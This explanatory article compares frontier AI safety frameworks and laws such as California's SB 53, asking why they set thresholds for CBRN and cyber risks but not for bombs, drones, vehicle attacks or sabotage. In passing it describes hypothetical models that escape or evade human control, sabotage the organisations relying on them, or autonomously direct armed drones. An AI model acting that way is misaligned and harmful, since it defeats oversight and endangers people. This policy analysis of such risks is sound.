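# Conventional mass-casualty attacks in AI risk frameworks

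## What CBRNE means and how AI risk thresholds work

A mass-casualty attack is an act of violence meant to kill or injure many people at once. Terrorists have killed far more people with bombs than with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on the gravest dangers those models might pose. Much of their text covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tabulates twelve such policies. A few of the policies have a catch-all heading such as "misuse", but none lists bombs, armed drones, vehicle attacks or the physical destruction of infrastructure as a threat it covers.

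The four conventional methods are explosives, weaponized drones, vehicle attacks and physical sabotage of infrastructure. Explosive attacks use a manufactured charge or an improvised explosive device (IED), which is a homemade bomb. Weaponized drones are uncrewed aircraft that drop a charge or carry one into the target. In a vehicle attack, the driver uses a car or truck as the weapon, usually against people on foot. Physical sabotage of infrastructure means directly damaging the equipment behind power, water, transport or communications, rather than hacking its computers. Many of the deaths it could cause would come later, among people who had lost the service.

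### CBRN, CBRNE and "weapons of mass destruction"

Military planners of the 1940s and 1950s spoke of ABC weapons, for atomic, biological and chemical. From the 1960s they used NBC, with "nuclear" in place of "atomic". In the 1990s they added an R for "radiological", making the term CBRN, to cover "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material. CBRNE, where the E stands for high-yield explosives, came into use in the 2000s as armies and emergency services faced more powerful improvised bombs.

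The wider term, CBRNE, reflects the fact that the same responders deal with explosives and the other hazards. A crew approaching a suspicious package does not know what is inside, and a dirty bomb set off with explosives is both a radiological and an explosive weapon. The US Army set up its 20th CBRNE Command in October 2004 to support military operations and civil authorities. Ireland's armed forces run CBRNE courses, and in Hong Kong a senior bomb-disposal officer founded the standing group that plans for CBRN incidents.

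American criminal law also counts explosives as weapons of mass destruction. In the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, section 2332a makes it a federal crime to use such a weapon, and its definition lists "any destructive device as defined in section 921" first, before toxic chemicals, biological agents and radiation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Q&A on the News*, answering a reader's question about the charge against the surviving suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing, explains that section 921 covers explosive and incendiary bombs, grenades and certain rockets and missiles. Congress passed the provision in 1994 and has since reworded its chemical and biological parts, but not the explosives part. Because the definition depends on the type of device and sets no minimum number of victims, a single grenade thrown at a federal building would qualify. The statute is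 therefore a poor guide to what counts as a catastrophe.

The US armed forces used a narrower definition of WMD than the criminal one. Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, quoted the military dictionary, whose entry covers only CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties" and excludes the means of carrying such a weapon where that is a separable part. AI developers' lists match this narrower usage. If they had used the criminal definition, the lists would have included bombs and the drones that carry them from the start. They would still have left out vehicle attacks and much sabotage, because neither the E in CBRNE nor the phrase "destructive device" clearly covers a truck driven into a crowd or equipment wrecked by hand.

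### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen firms had followed by mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

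Setting a risk threshold begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of attacker could use AI to do severe harm. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work backward to what an AI model might contribute. They can also start from something AI models do well and ask how someone might abuse it. Either way, the threat model must specify the attacker's skill and resources, the task the attacker would struggle to complete, and how an AI model would help with it.

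The developer then tests whether a model can give that help. The easier method is to ask it exam-style questions and compare its scores with those of human experts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, suggests a test closer to an experiment, in which technically trained non-experts attempt harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work, with and without the model, and evaluators compare the results. To try to rule out a dangerous ability, the template also suggests that evaluators pick a task that any model with that ability should manage, and show that this model cannot do it. The failure counts only if the evaluators have tried hard to make the model succeed, including by retraining it and connecting it to useful tools, since an attacker who had stolen the model could do the same.

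A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that is considered too dangerous to leave without safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR excerpted in December 2025, one threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. A higher threshold is the ability to substantially help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes.

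Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, such as trained refusals and filters on questions and answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. The developer must then judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If they don't, it must delay release, and under eight of the twelve policies METR examined, it may also have to stop development. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company commit to a response before the dangerous ability exists, without paying for the safeguards before they are needed.

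Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the other tools available, so it depends on which tools the comparison includes. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's initial assessment uses a 2023 baseline. Microsoft compares the model with the tools available now, including models that anyone can download. Meta also counts other companies' frontier models among the existing tools.

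A baseline fixed at a particular date gives a steady standard, but a company that keeps to it may hold back a model while less careful rivals release theirs. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five models appear in turn and each raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over what was already available, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by ten points. The choice of baseline matters especially for bombs, because people could find a good deal of published material on them before chatbots existed, and every baseline in use would count it.

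Frameworks also set a minimum severity for the harms they count, but developers share no standard figure. The Forum describes severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage. METR's template offers "thousands of deaths" or billions of dollars in damage as one possible definition. A bombing that killed 200 people would be a national disaster, but its death toll would be below both the Register's and METR's thresholds.

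Finally, a risk needs an owner, the team or agency responsible for assessing it and acting on the result. A developer that adopts the METR template names one person with primary responsibility for ensuring that the tests are run, that they are a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, and that safeguards keep pace. If a danger has no threshold, the framework requires no test for it, so nobody has a result to act on, although other staff may address it under the company's usage policy, its rules on what users may ask for.

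### How the list came to read "CBRN and cyber"

The list took shape over about ten months, in texts that governments and companies wrote for different purposes. In July 2023 several American AI companies made voluntary commitments, which the Biden White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have testers attack their new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and to give significant attention to five subjects. "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" came first, with no mention of nuclear weapons. The others, in order, were cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting models to tools, "including the capacity to control physical systems"; self-replication; and societal harms such as bias. The commitments contain nothing on explosives or on physical attacks against infrastructure.

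President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by their ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten security, public health or the economy. It gave three examples: lowering the barrier for non-experts to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Because the words "such as by" introduce these examples, the definition left room for other dangers, including bombs. The reporting rules were narrower and, until official testing guidance appeared, required developers to send the government any red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events".

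Two of the order's provisions on infrastructure could bear on physical attacks. Biden told the Secretary of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether AI could produce outputs that represent nuclear, biological, chemical, "critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards". That wording is broad enough to include help with physical sabotage, though the order does not mention it explicitly. He also told agencies to assess how AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to "physical attacks", but that provision concerned AI that operators install in their own systems rather than chatbots that a saboteur might consult. The order's definitions and its provisions on model testing, infrastructure and CBRN threats do not mention explosives. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and some similar tasks returned in a 2026 order, according to the Congressional Research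 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

In 2023, the G7 governments drew up a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima Process. METR's template lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as hazards, with a blank line for anything a developer wants to add. METR cites the Hiroshima Process as a comparison for this list.

In Seoul in May 2024, the UK government and its South Korean co-hosts announced that sixteen companies would publish safety frameworks. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and assign roles and resources for the work. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, names no weapons, so each company was free to include explosives among the risks it covered.

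A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union were more specific. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised severe risks in models that could help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons "as well as their means of delivery", and in models that could escape human oversight. The passage does not mention cyberattacks or radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cover a drone carrying a chemical agent but not one carrying a bomb.

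So the official lists differed, and "CBRN and cyber" is better seen as the shared list that companies settled on afterwards. By June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, and said other subjects might be added. None of the earlier texts gives a reason for leaving explosives out. The Seoul ministers offer a hint, since they tied their concern to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which ban whole classes of weapon. States also have a treaty on terrorist bombings, which Congress put into US law in 2002, but it makes the act a crime and leaves explosives themselves legal for armies, mines and quarries. This difference may explain part of the omission, because a developer can more easily draw a line around a weapon that nobody may lawfully have. But it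 doesn't explain why cyberattacks were included, since their tools also have lawful uses.

### AI that advises an attacker and AI that guides a weapon

The thresholds for weapons mostly assume that AI acts as an adviser. The model answers a person's questions, but the person still has to find the materials, make the weapon and carry out the attack. Uplift is a sensible measure in this case because evaluators can compare how people perform with and without the model's help. The company running the model can also intervene by refusing the request or closing the account.

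AI can instead be a component of the weapon, as when software on board a drone recognises a target and steers towards it. Refusals and account bans do not work at that point, because no one is prompting the software and it may run without a connection to any company's servers. A test of a chatbot's answers would not measure how much the software helps the drone reach its target.

These texts' provisions for developers also tend not to cover software of this kind. Executive Order 14110 placed reporting duties on companies developing "dual-use" models, which it defined as models trained on broad data, usable in many settings, and having "at least tens of billions of parameters". The Seoul company commitments cover only "highly capable general-purpose" systems. A program that only tracks vehicles in a video feed can have far fewer parameters and is not general-purpose.

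The two roles can overlap. A general-purpose model might help someone write or adapt guidance software. It would still be an adviser, but the software it helped with would end up inside a weapon. A model with access to a machine's controls could also issue the commands itself. The companies came closest to addressing that case in 2023, when they promised the White House to test for "the capacity to control physical systems". Two years later, none of the threats that METR found in the companies' own policies corresponded to that capacity.

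## What AI companies' frameworks cover, and the tests a risk must pass

In April 2026 Meta returned to the danger of AI that controls physical systems, which the companies had raised with the White House in 2023. Under the heading "physical autonomy", the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a model that directs machinery, such as a swarm of commercial drones, to kill people or destroy infrastructure much more easily than human operators could. Meta is also concerned about AI that runs a power grid or a water plant and causes harm there, through its own malicious behaviour or because an attacker has manipulated it. No other passage in the current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describes an attack by any of the four conventional methods.

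Meta has not set a threshold for physical autonomy. It classes the danger as "emerging", a label for outcomes that might be catastrophic but for which it considers the available tests too immature. In the first test it sketches, a model tries to steer a drone through simple or moderately difficult tasks in a simulator, or to write software that does. If the model could do neither, Meta might conclude that it could not do so in the real world. A model that succeeded might then be tested with real equipment in a controlled setting. Meta might use publicly available control software for the test, because it assumes attackers with better private software could probably build their own specialised models anyway. In the sample scenario, a person starts the machines and then leaves them to the AI, so the scenario would not cover a chatbot that only advised a human pilot.

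### What the current versions name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has begun to replace it. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the rewrite came after the company's Astra model neared the top threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that threshold. It was still applying the framework then, and linked to the April 2025 version. A companion document on legal duties, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, kept the framework as the foundation of the company's approach.

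Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, sets misuse thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation", meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Its other thresholds cover AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research.

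| Company and version | Weapons and attacks with a threshold | Conventional methods named | Where infrastructure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | None | Only as a target of hacking ("military or industrial systems") |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | None; "weapons development" appears as a field of research that AI might automate | Not as a target; energy appears as a field of research |
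| Google, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | None | Not in the misuse thresholds |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including mass fraud | Drones and physical destruction of infrastructure, as an emerging risk without a threshold | As a physical target and as something AI might operate, both under the emerging risk |

The "chemical" category does not include explosives, because in arms control a chemical weapon is one that harms through toxicity. The frameworks do not mention vehicle attacks. OpenAI's cyber threshold could cover a group that used malware to cut off a city's water, but not one that used physical tools to do it.

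xAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among the twelve developers in METR's comparison, which found no conventional method in any of their policies. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Microsoft and Amazon belong, reported that every member's framework covered at least two of the three areas on which it saw a consensus emerging. In its account, critical infrastructure comes up as something that hackers attack.

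Anthropic's framework mentions "weapons development", which could cover conventional arms. The phrase is one example in a threshold for AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. The other examples are energy, robotics and AI itself. A model that designed a new generation of military drones might meet the threshold, but one that helped a single person build a bomb would not. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and which could accelerate the other threats.

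Anthropic and OpenAI no longer set thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic's thresholds covered all of CBRN before the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI moved both kinds of weapon to its "research categories", which it promises to study further. It reasoned that much of the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. Meta lists both among its emerging risks and says that lack of access to materials holds back nuclear attackers more than lack of expert knowledge does.

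Of the four companies, only Google still has a threshold for all of CBRN, so a proposal to add explosives goes against recent practice. Two developers have declined to set thresholds for nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive than any truck bomb, partly because a chatbot gives little help with an attacker's main obstacles. Anyone who wants a threshold for bombs has to show that a chatbot would help more with the main obstacles to a bombing.

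### The two published entry tests

The Frontier Model Forum considers frontier frameworks especially valuable for risks that share four features. The first is heightened marginal risk, meaning the model must add danger beyond that posed by a search engine or other tool that works about as well. The Forum's example is a model that enables low-skilled people to build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could make before. The second is severity and scale. The third is credibility, meaning there is a believable path to extreme harm, though the Forum accepts that a credible risk may be unlikely. The fourth is velocity and irreversibility, meaning the harm may be immediate or impossible to undo, often with too little warning for the developer to react.

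OpenAI turned similar ideas into conditions. It tracks a capability, which means testing for it in each major release and preparing safeguards, if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm in that area.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the area contains a plausible threat model that would produce severe harm.
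4. **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold is ten times the Forum's "tens of billions". OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

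OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework as one influence on its criteria, and Meta still uses four: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but a plausible risk must have at least one scenario that evaluators can simulate. It doesn't attach a number to "catastrophic". Anthropic's policy has no such checklist and describes catastrophic risk in general as covering dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Ordinary bombings fall far short of that. OpenAI's test is therefore the most useful for assessing a conventional attack, because it has both a list of conditions and a numerical threshold.

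### A truck bombing under OpenAI's five criteria

Suppose a man with no training in explosives relies on an AI model to plan a truck bombing that kills 150 people. OpenAI's plausibility criterion requires a path from the model's help to a severe harm, so the size of the attack already matters at this step. If the criterion required only that investigators could trace a path from the model's help to the deaths, this case would easily meet it.

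The risk is probably measurable, because evaluators could run the same kind of trial with novices as they do for other weapons. They would learn little about offline steps, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention, but a written test of biological knowledge has the same limitation.

The attack is not severe enough to meet OpenAI's criterion. Even if "thousands" starts at 2,000, the bomber would have to gravely injure 1,850 survivors in addition to killing 150 people. Qualifying through economic damage would be no easier, since the damage would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Explosives as a class could still qualify, because OpenAI asks for "a plausible threat model within the capability area that would create severe harm", and the capability area here would be help with explosives in general. An advocate of a threshold could satisfy the criterion by describing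 a credible attack, or a coordinated series of attacks, in which bombs killed or gravely injured thousands and an AI model made a real difference.

Whether the bombing is net new depends on how the outcome is described. If it is "a truck bomb kills 150 people", it fails the test, since bombers managed that long before 2021. But OpenAI requires that nobody could have realised the outcome as described, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If the description is "a man with no training and no accomplices kills 150 people with a truck bomb", the answer depends on uplift, even though the method is old, because the test is whether such a man could have done it with the manuals, videos and search engines of 2021.

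The reference to cost makes the criterion even looser. Read literally, it would count any attack that AI made somewhat cheaper as net new, which could include almost any crime that involves planning. OpenAI does not say how large the saving has to be. A workable version would need a minimum difference, such as doubling the attacker's chance of success or removing the need for an expert. Without a minimum, two careful assessors could agree on all the facts about the truck bombing and still disagree about whether it was net new.

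Meta's version of the criterion has the same wording about scale, actor and cost, but Meta has relaxed the test it applies to risks that meet the criterion. In its 2025 framework, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In the 2026 version, it is whether the model would "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A model could easily be a material factor in a bombing that was possible without it, but Meta would apply this test only if bombings had first qualified as net new and catastrophic.

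The truck bombing passes the last criterion without argument, because the victims die at once.

Other conventional methods face different obstacles. A single vehicle attack is even less likely than a truck bomb to cause thousands of casualties, and driving is a common skill. A drone swarm might reach that scale if software replaced the many pilots it would otherwise need, but the risk is difficult to measure, which is where Meta has stopped. Sabotage of a power or water system could conceivably kill thousands, but many of the deaths would come over days or weeks, while engineers restored service and governments brought in supplies. A strict assessor might therefore say the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

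That objection would apply equally to cyberattacks on the same systems, which OpenAI tracks. A blackout caused by physical sabotage is no easier to remedy than one caused by malware, and repairing the damaged equipment would sometimes take longer. Scale is a better reason to treat the two differently. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI-assisted cyberattacks could affect several critical systems simultaneously. A hacker can reuse the same code against many targets, whereas saboteurs have to reach each site in person or send a machine there. This difference would weaken if one person could direct many machines at once, as in Meta's drone scenario.

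### Chemical weapons and the argument from frequency

OpenAI's treatment of chemical weapons is harder to reconcile with leaving out bombs. OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category but says biological threats could be more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. A model reaches the "High" threshold, the lower of two, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI associates this threshold with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terror attacks by non-state groups.

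The word "frequency" makes the number of attacks part of the danger, along with the size of the worst one. By the same reasoning, if a model's help led to 20 extra truck bombings that each killed 150 people, the total harm would be 3,000 deaths. No single attack would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the series would if assessors could add the deaths together, though the framework has no rule on whether they can.

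OpenAI's general definition of the High level adds to the difficulty because it covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The "Critical" level above it is for threats without precedent. So a weapon does not have to be new to count at the High level. Similarly, one of OpenAI's stated concerns about cyberattacks is that a model could automate and scale up attacks that already happen.

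The best reply is that the frequency of attacks matters only once a category is severe enough to qualify. Chemical and biological weapons belong on the list because the worst plausible chemical attack could kill thousands of people, and the worst biological one millions. More attempts then matter because each is another chance of the worst outcome. Suppose one such attack in 50 killed 5,000 people and the other 49 killed nobody. The average would be 100 deaths per attack, fewer than in the truck bombing, but only this category would include an attack on the scale the framework is meant to prevent. More truck bombings would mean more attacks of roughly the same limited size.

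Two practical considerations support the reply. Novices lack the laboratory skills that chemical and biological weapons require, so expert advice may change what they can do, while instructions for bombs were already circulating. Adding chemical weapons to a category that already includes biological ones also takes OpenAI little extra work, because the two share much of their subject matter and OpenAI uses the biological tests for both.

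The reply works for OpenAI as long as the worst plausible bombing would cause well below thousands of casualties, which has to be checked against the historical record. Anyone who gives this reply must also accept that a framework exists to prevent rare disasters, not to reduce the total number of deaths from AI-assisted violence. That view is defensible, but bombs have the worse record on total deaths.

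Meta's list is harder to defend in this way. One of its catastrophic outcomes is mass fraud, including long-running romance and investment scams, which criminals ran profitably before chatbots existed. Meta includes these scams because AI could make them far cheaper and faster to run, and because total losses could be large even though each victim loses a limited amount. Another is the spread of "medium-impact" chemical or biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario under that heading, a small group uses AI to increase the effect of an attack that would otherwise have had little. If a catastrophic-risk framework should cover moderately destructive chemical attacks by unskilled people, Meta needs a separate reason to leave out similar attacks with bombs.

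Google created a similar asymmetry in April 2026, when it added a lower tier for CBRN weapons called a "tracked capability level". The tier applies when a model's help creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm", and Google applies its safeguards and approval process in proportion to the smaller danger. A chemical attack that killed 150 people could fall within the tier, depending on where Google draws the line between significant and severe, but a bombing with the same death toll would not, because the only weapons it covers are CBRN. Google says it may create such levels for other risks as its threat models develop, so it could in principle add explosives without having to call them catastrophic.

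### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum argues that drastic measures such as delaying a release or halting development make sense for a small set of extreme risks that ordinary risk management may not handle. It compares these measures to the precautions that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors reserve for their worst cases. A general-purpose model could contribute to many kinds of harm, so a developer that set a threshold for each would spread its testers thinly. The Forum also notes that countries broadly agree about the dangers on the current list, while views of many other AI harms vary between cultures.

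Each risk category added to a framework creates ongoing work. For every category it tracks, OpenAI maintains a threat model as well as tests and safeguards, and a group of its senior staff reviews the results. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users, who for explosives would include mining engineers, demolition firms, chemistry teachers and bomb-disposal teams.

A company can still address a risk that its framework leaves out. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, it assigned the subject to its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In the framework itself, OpenAI says that it trains models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and that it tests those refusals. Developers can likewise handle requests about bombs through usage policies.

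These are good arguments against giving bombs a full threshold, which could lead to a halt in development. They are much weaker against a less demanding commitment. For its research categories, OpenAI commits only to developing threat models, working on ways to measure the danger and publishing summaries where feasible. Meta has made a comparable start on physical autonomy in little more than a page of its framework. A developer could do as much for explosives or sabotage with little effort, and would then have evidence to help decide whether they warranted more.

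In 2024, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, raised a different objection to the short list. In *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the focus on hypothetical CBRN weapons had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where errors can kill civilians.

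The structure of the frameworks partly supports this criticism. OpenAI designs its safeguards against malicious users who exploit the model and misaligned models that cause harm on their own. An army that uses a model under contract to help choose targets for conventional bombs is neither of these, even if the model's mistakes kill many people. Adding explosives to the list of misuse risks would not change that, because the army would be an authorised customer. Procurement rules, contracts and the laws of war are better suited to such uses than a test of how much a model helps a novice. The objection does show that a short list of risks guides public attention as well as testing budgets, and that a danger can be missing from the list for reasons unrelated to how many people it kills.

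### How companies justify what they leave out

A short list of risks is easier to trust if the developer explains what it left out, and most have not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One assessor scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and at least two other researchers checked the scores for consistency. The weighted totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

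One criterion was whether a developer documented its reasons for excluding a risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10 per cent on it. Nine of the twelve developers monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and most did not say why they chose those and not others. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Meta credit for publishing criteria for inclusion, but found that neither had explained how the excluded categories did not meet them. Cohere, unusually, was open about rejecting some risks, excluding nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI and arguing that studies of these dangers lacked mature methods and clear threat models.

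The twelve developers scored even lower on processes for identifying kinds of risk not yet on their lists, all between 0 and 10 per cent. None published the estimates of probability and severity that an outsider would need to compare a listed risk, such as chemical weapons, with an unlisted one, such as truck bombs.

The scores call for some caution. The researchers, most of them at the risk-management group SaferAI, measured the policies against an ideal they call aspirational. They judged what companies had written down, which may differ from what their staff do. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. Several of the documents have changed since the review, which covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and the predecessor of Meta's current framework.

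Some of the newer texts do more to address the criticism. Meta now commits to holding workshops with experts, including outside experts where relevant, to identify new catastrophic outcomes. Google says that it considers a wide range of risks in its research and continues to look for other areas where severe harm could arise. Anthropic's rewritten policy requires the company to state, in each regular risk report, the criteria it used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. Those reports would be the natural place for Anthropic to give any reason it has for leaving out conventional attacks.

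So far, the companies have explained their choices mostly when they removed or downgraded a risk, as OpenAI did with persuasion and with nuclear and radiological weapons. Meta explained its position on nuclear weapons in one sentence. A similar explanation might well apply to truck bombs, but none of the four frameworks gives one for explosives or vehicle attacks.

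## Which laws, codes and government testers cover these attacks

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's client alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for "catastrophic risk", a term the statute defines. A company can omit any danger outside that definition without giving a reason.

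New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Two hypothetical attacks, each killing 60 people, illustrate how these measures differ. In one, a man plans a bombing with a chatbot's help. In the other, a general-purpose AI model directs armed drones without meaningful human oversight.

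| Text | Minimum severity | Bombing planned with a chatbot | Drones directed by an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Probably outside | Inside |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Probably outside | Inside |
| SB 1047, vetoed | "Mass casualties", with no number, or $500 million in damage | Possibly inside, through a clause on comparable harms | Inside |
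| EU code, voluntary | No number | Developer judges whether to assess the risk in advance, but must report the deaths | Same, unless the model escapes human control, a risk every developer must assess |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to harm above the minimum in a single incident. A bombing that killed 10 people and seriously injured 41 would be large enough, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands. But the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

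- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The chatbot-assisted bombing has enough victims, but a bomb is not a CBRN weapon unless it spreads something like radioactive material, and the chatbot has not escaped anyone's control. Only the provision on autonomous crime might still apply. A lawyer could argue that a person who gave the same advice would be an accomplice to murder, whom California law treats as a murderer. The argument is weak because a human asked for the advice and carried out the attack. The legislature also left the phrase "aiding and abetting" out of SB 53, after using it in SB 1047 the year before.

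The drone attack fits the same provision much better, since deliberately killing 60 people would be murder if a human did it. The type of weapon makes no difference, so the provision would also cover a model that set off bombs or drove trucks into a crowd by itself. However, the statute does not define "meaningful" human intervention. If a man chose the crowd, launched the drones and left everything else to the model, the developer could argue that his choice of target was a meaningful intervention.

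SB 53 also covers conventional attacks only if the frontier model does the killing itself. Its computing threshold, like the size limit in Executive Order 14110, leaves out small programs that guide drones. *Mind the Gap* objects to computing thresholds in general, arguing that the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. Drone guidance software, for example, can need little computing and still make a weapon more lethal.

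The short list of crimes includes neither arson nor vandalism. If the drones wrecked $2 billion worth of electrical equipment and hurt nobody, the damage would be twice the minimum, but the attack would count only if it was part of an extortion scheme or the model had escaped control. A cyberattack that did the same damage would count if the model carried it out on its own.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" in a source other than a foundation model. If the legislature added explosives to the weapons list, this exclusion would still protect the developer of a chatbot that only repeated a published manual, but it might not if the chatbot answered a bomber's follow-up questions and corrected his mistakes, which a manual cannot do. The absence of explosives from the list therefore matters most when a model gives help that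 is hard to get elsewhere.

The case for a short list in company frameworks applies to the statute too, since developers know what to test when a weapon is named. Politics also affected the bill's final scope. Lawmakers narrowed several definitions and added the exclusion for public information to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

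The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the law "very light-touch", because developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks but the state does not prescribe a standard. If such a risk causes harm, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

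The developer would probably have no duty under SB 53 to report the chatbot-assisted bombing. The main exception is that developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights if it results in death or injury, whatever the weapon and however few the victims. A bombing planned with a stolen copy of a model might therefore be reportable.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not require a review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the types of attack the law covers, so adding explosives would probably take new action by the legislature.

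### New York's RAISE Act

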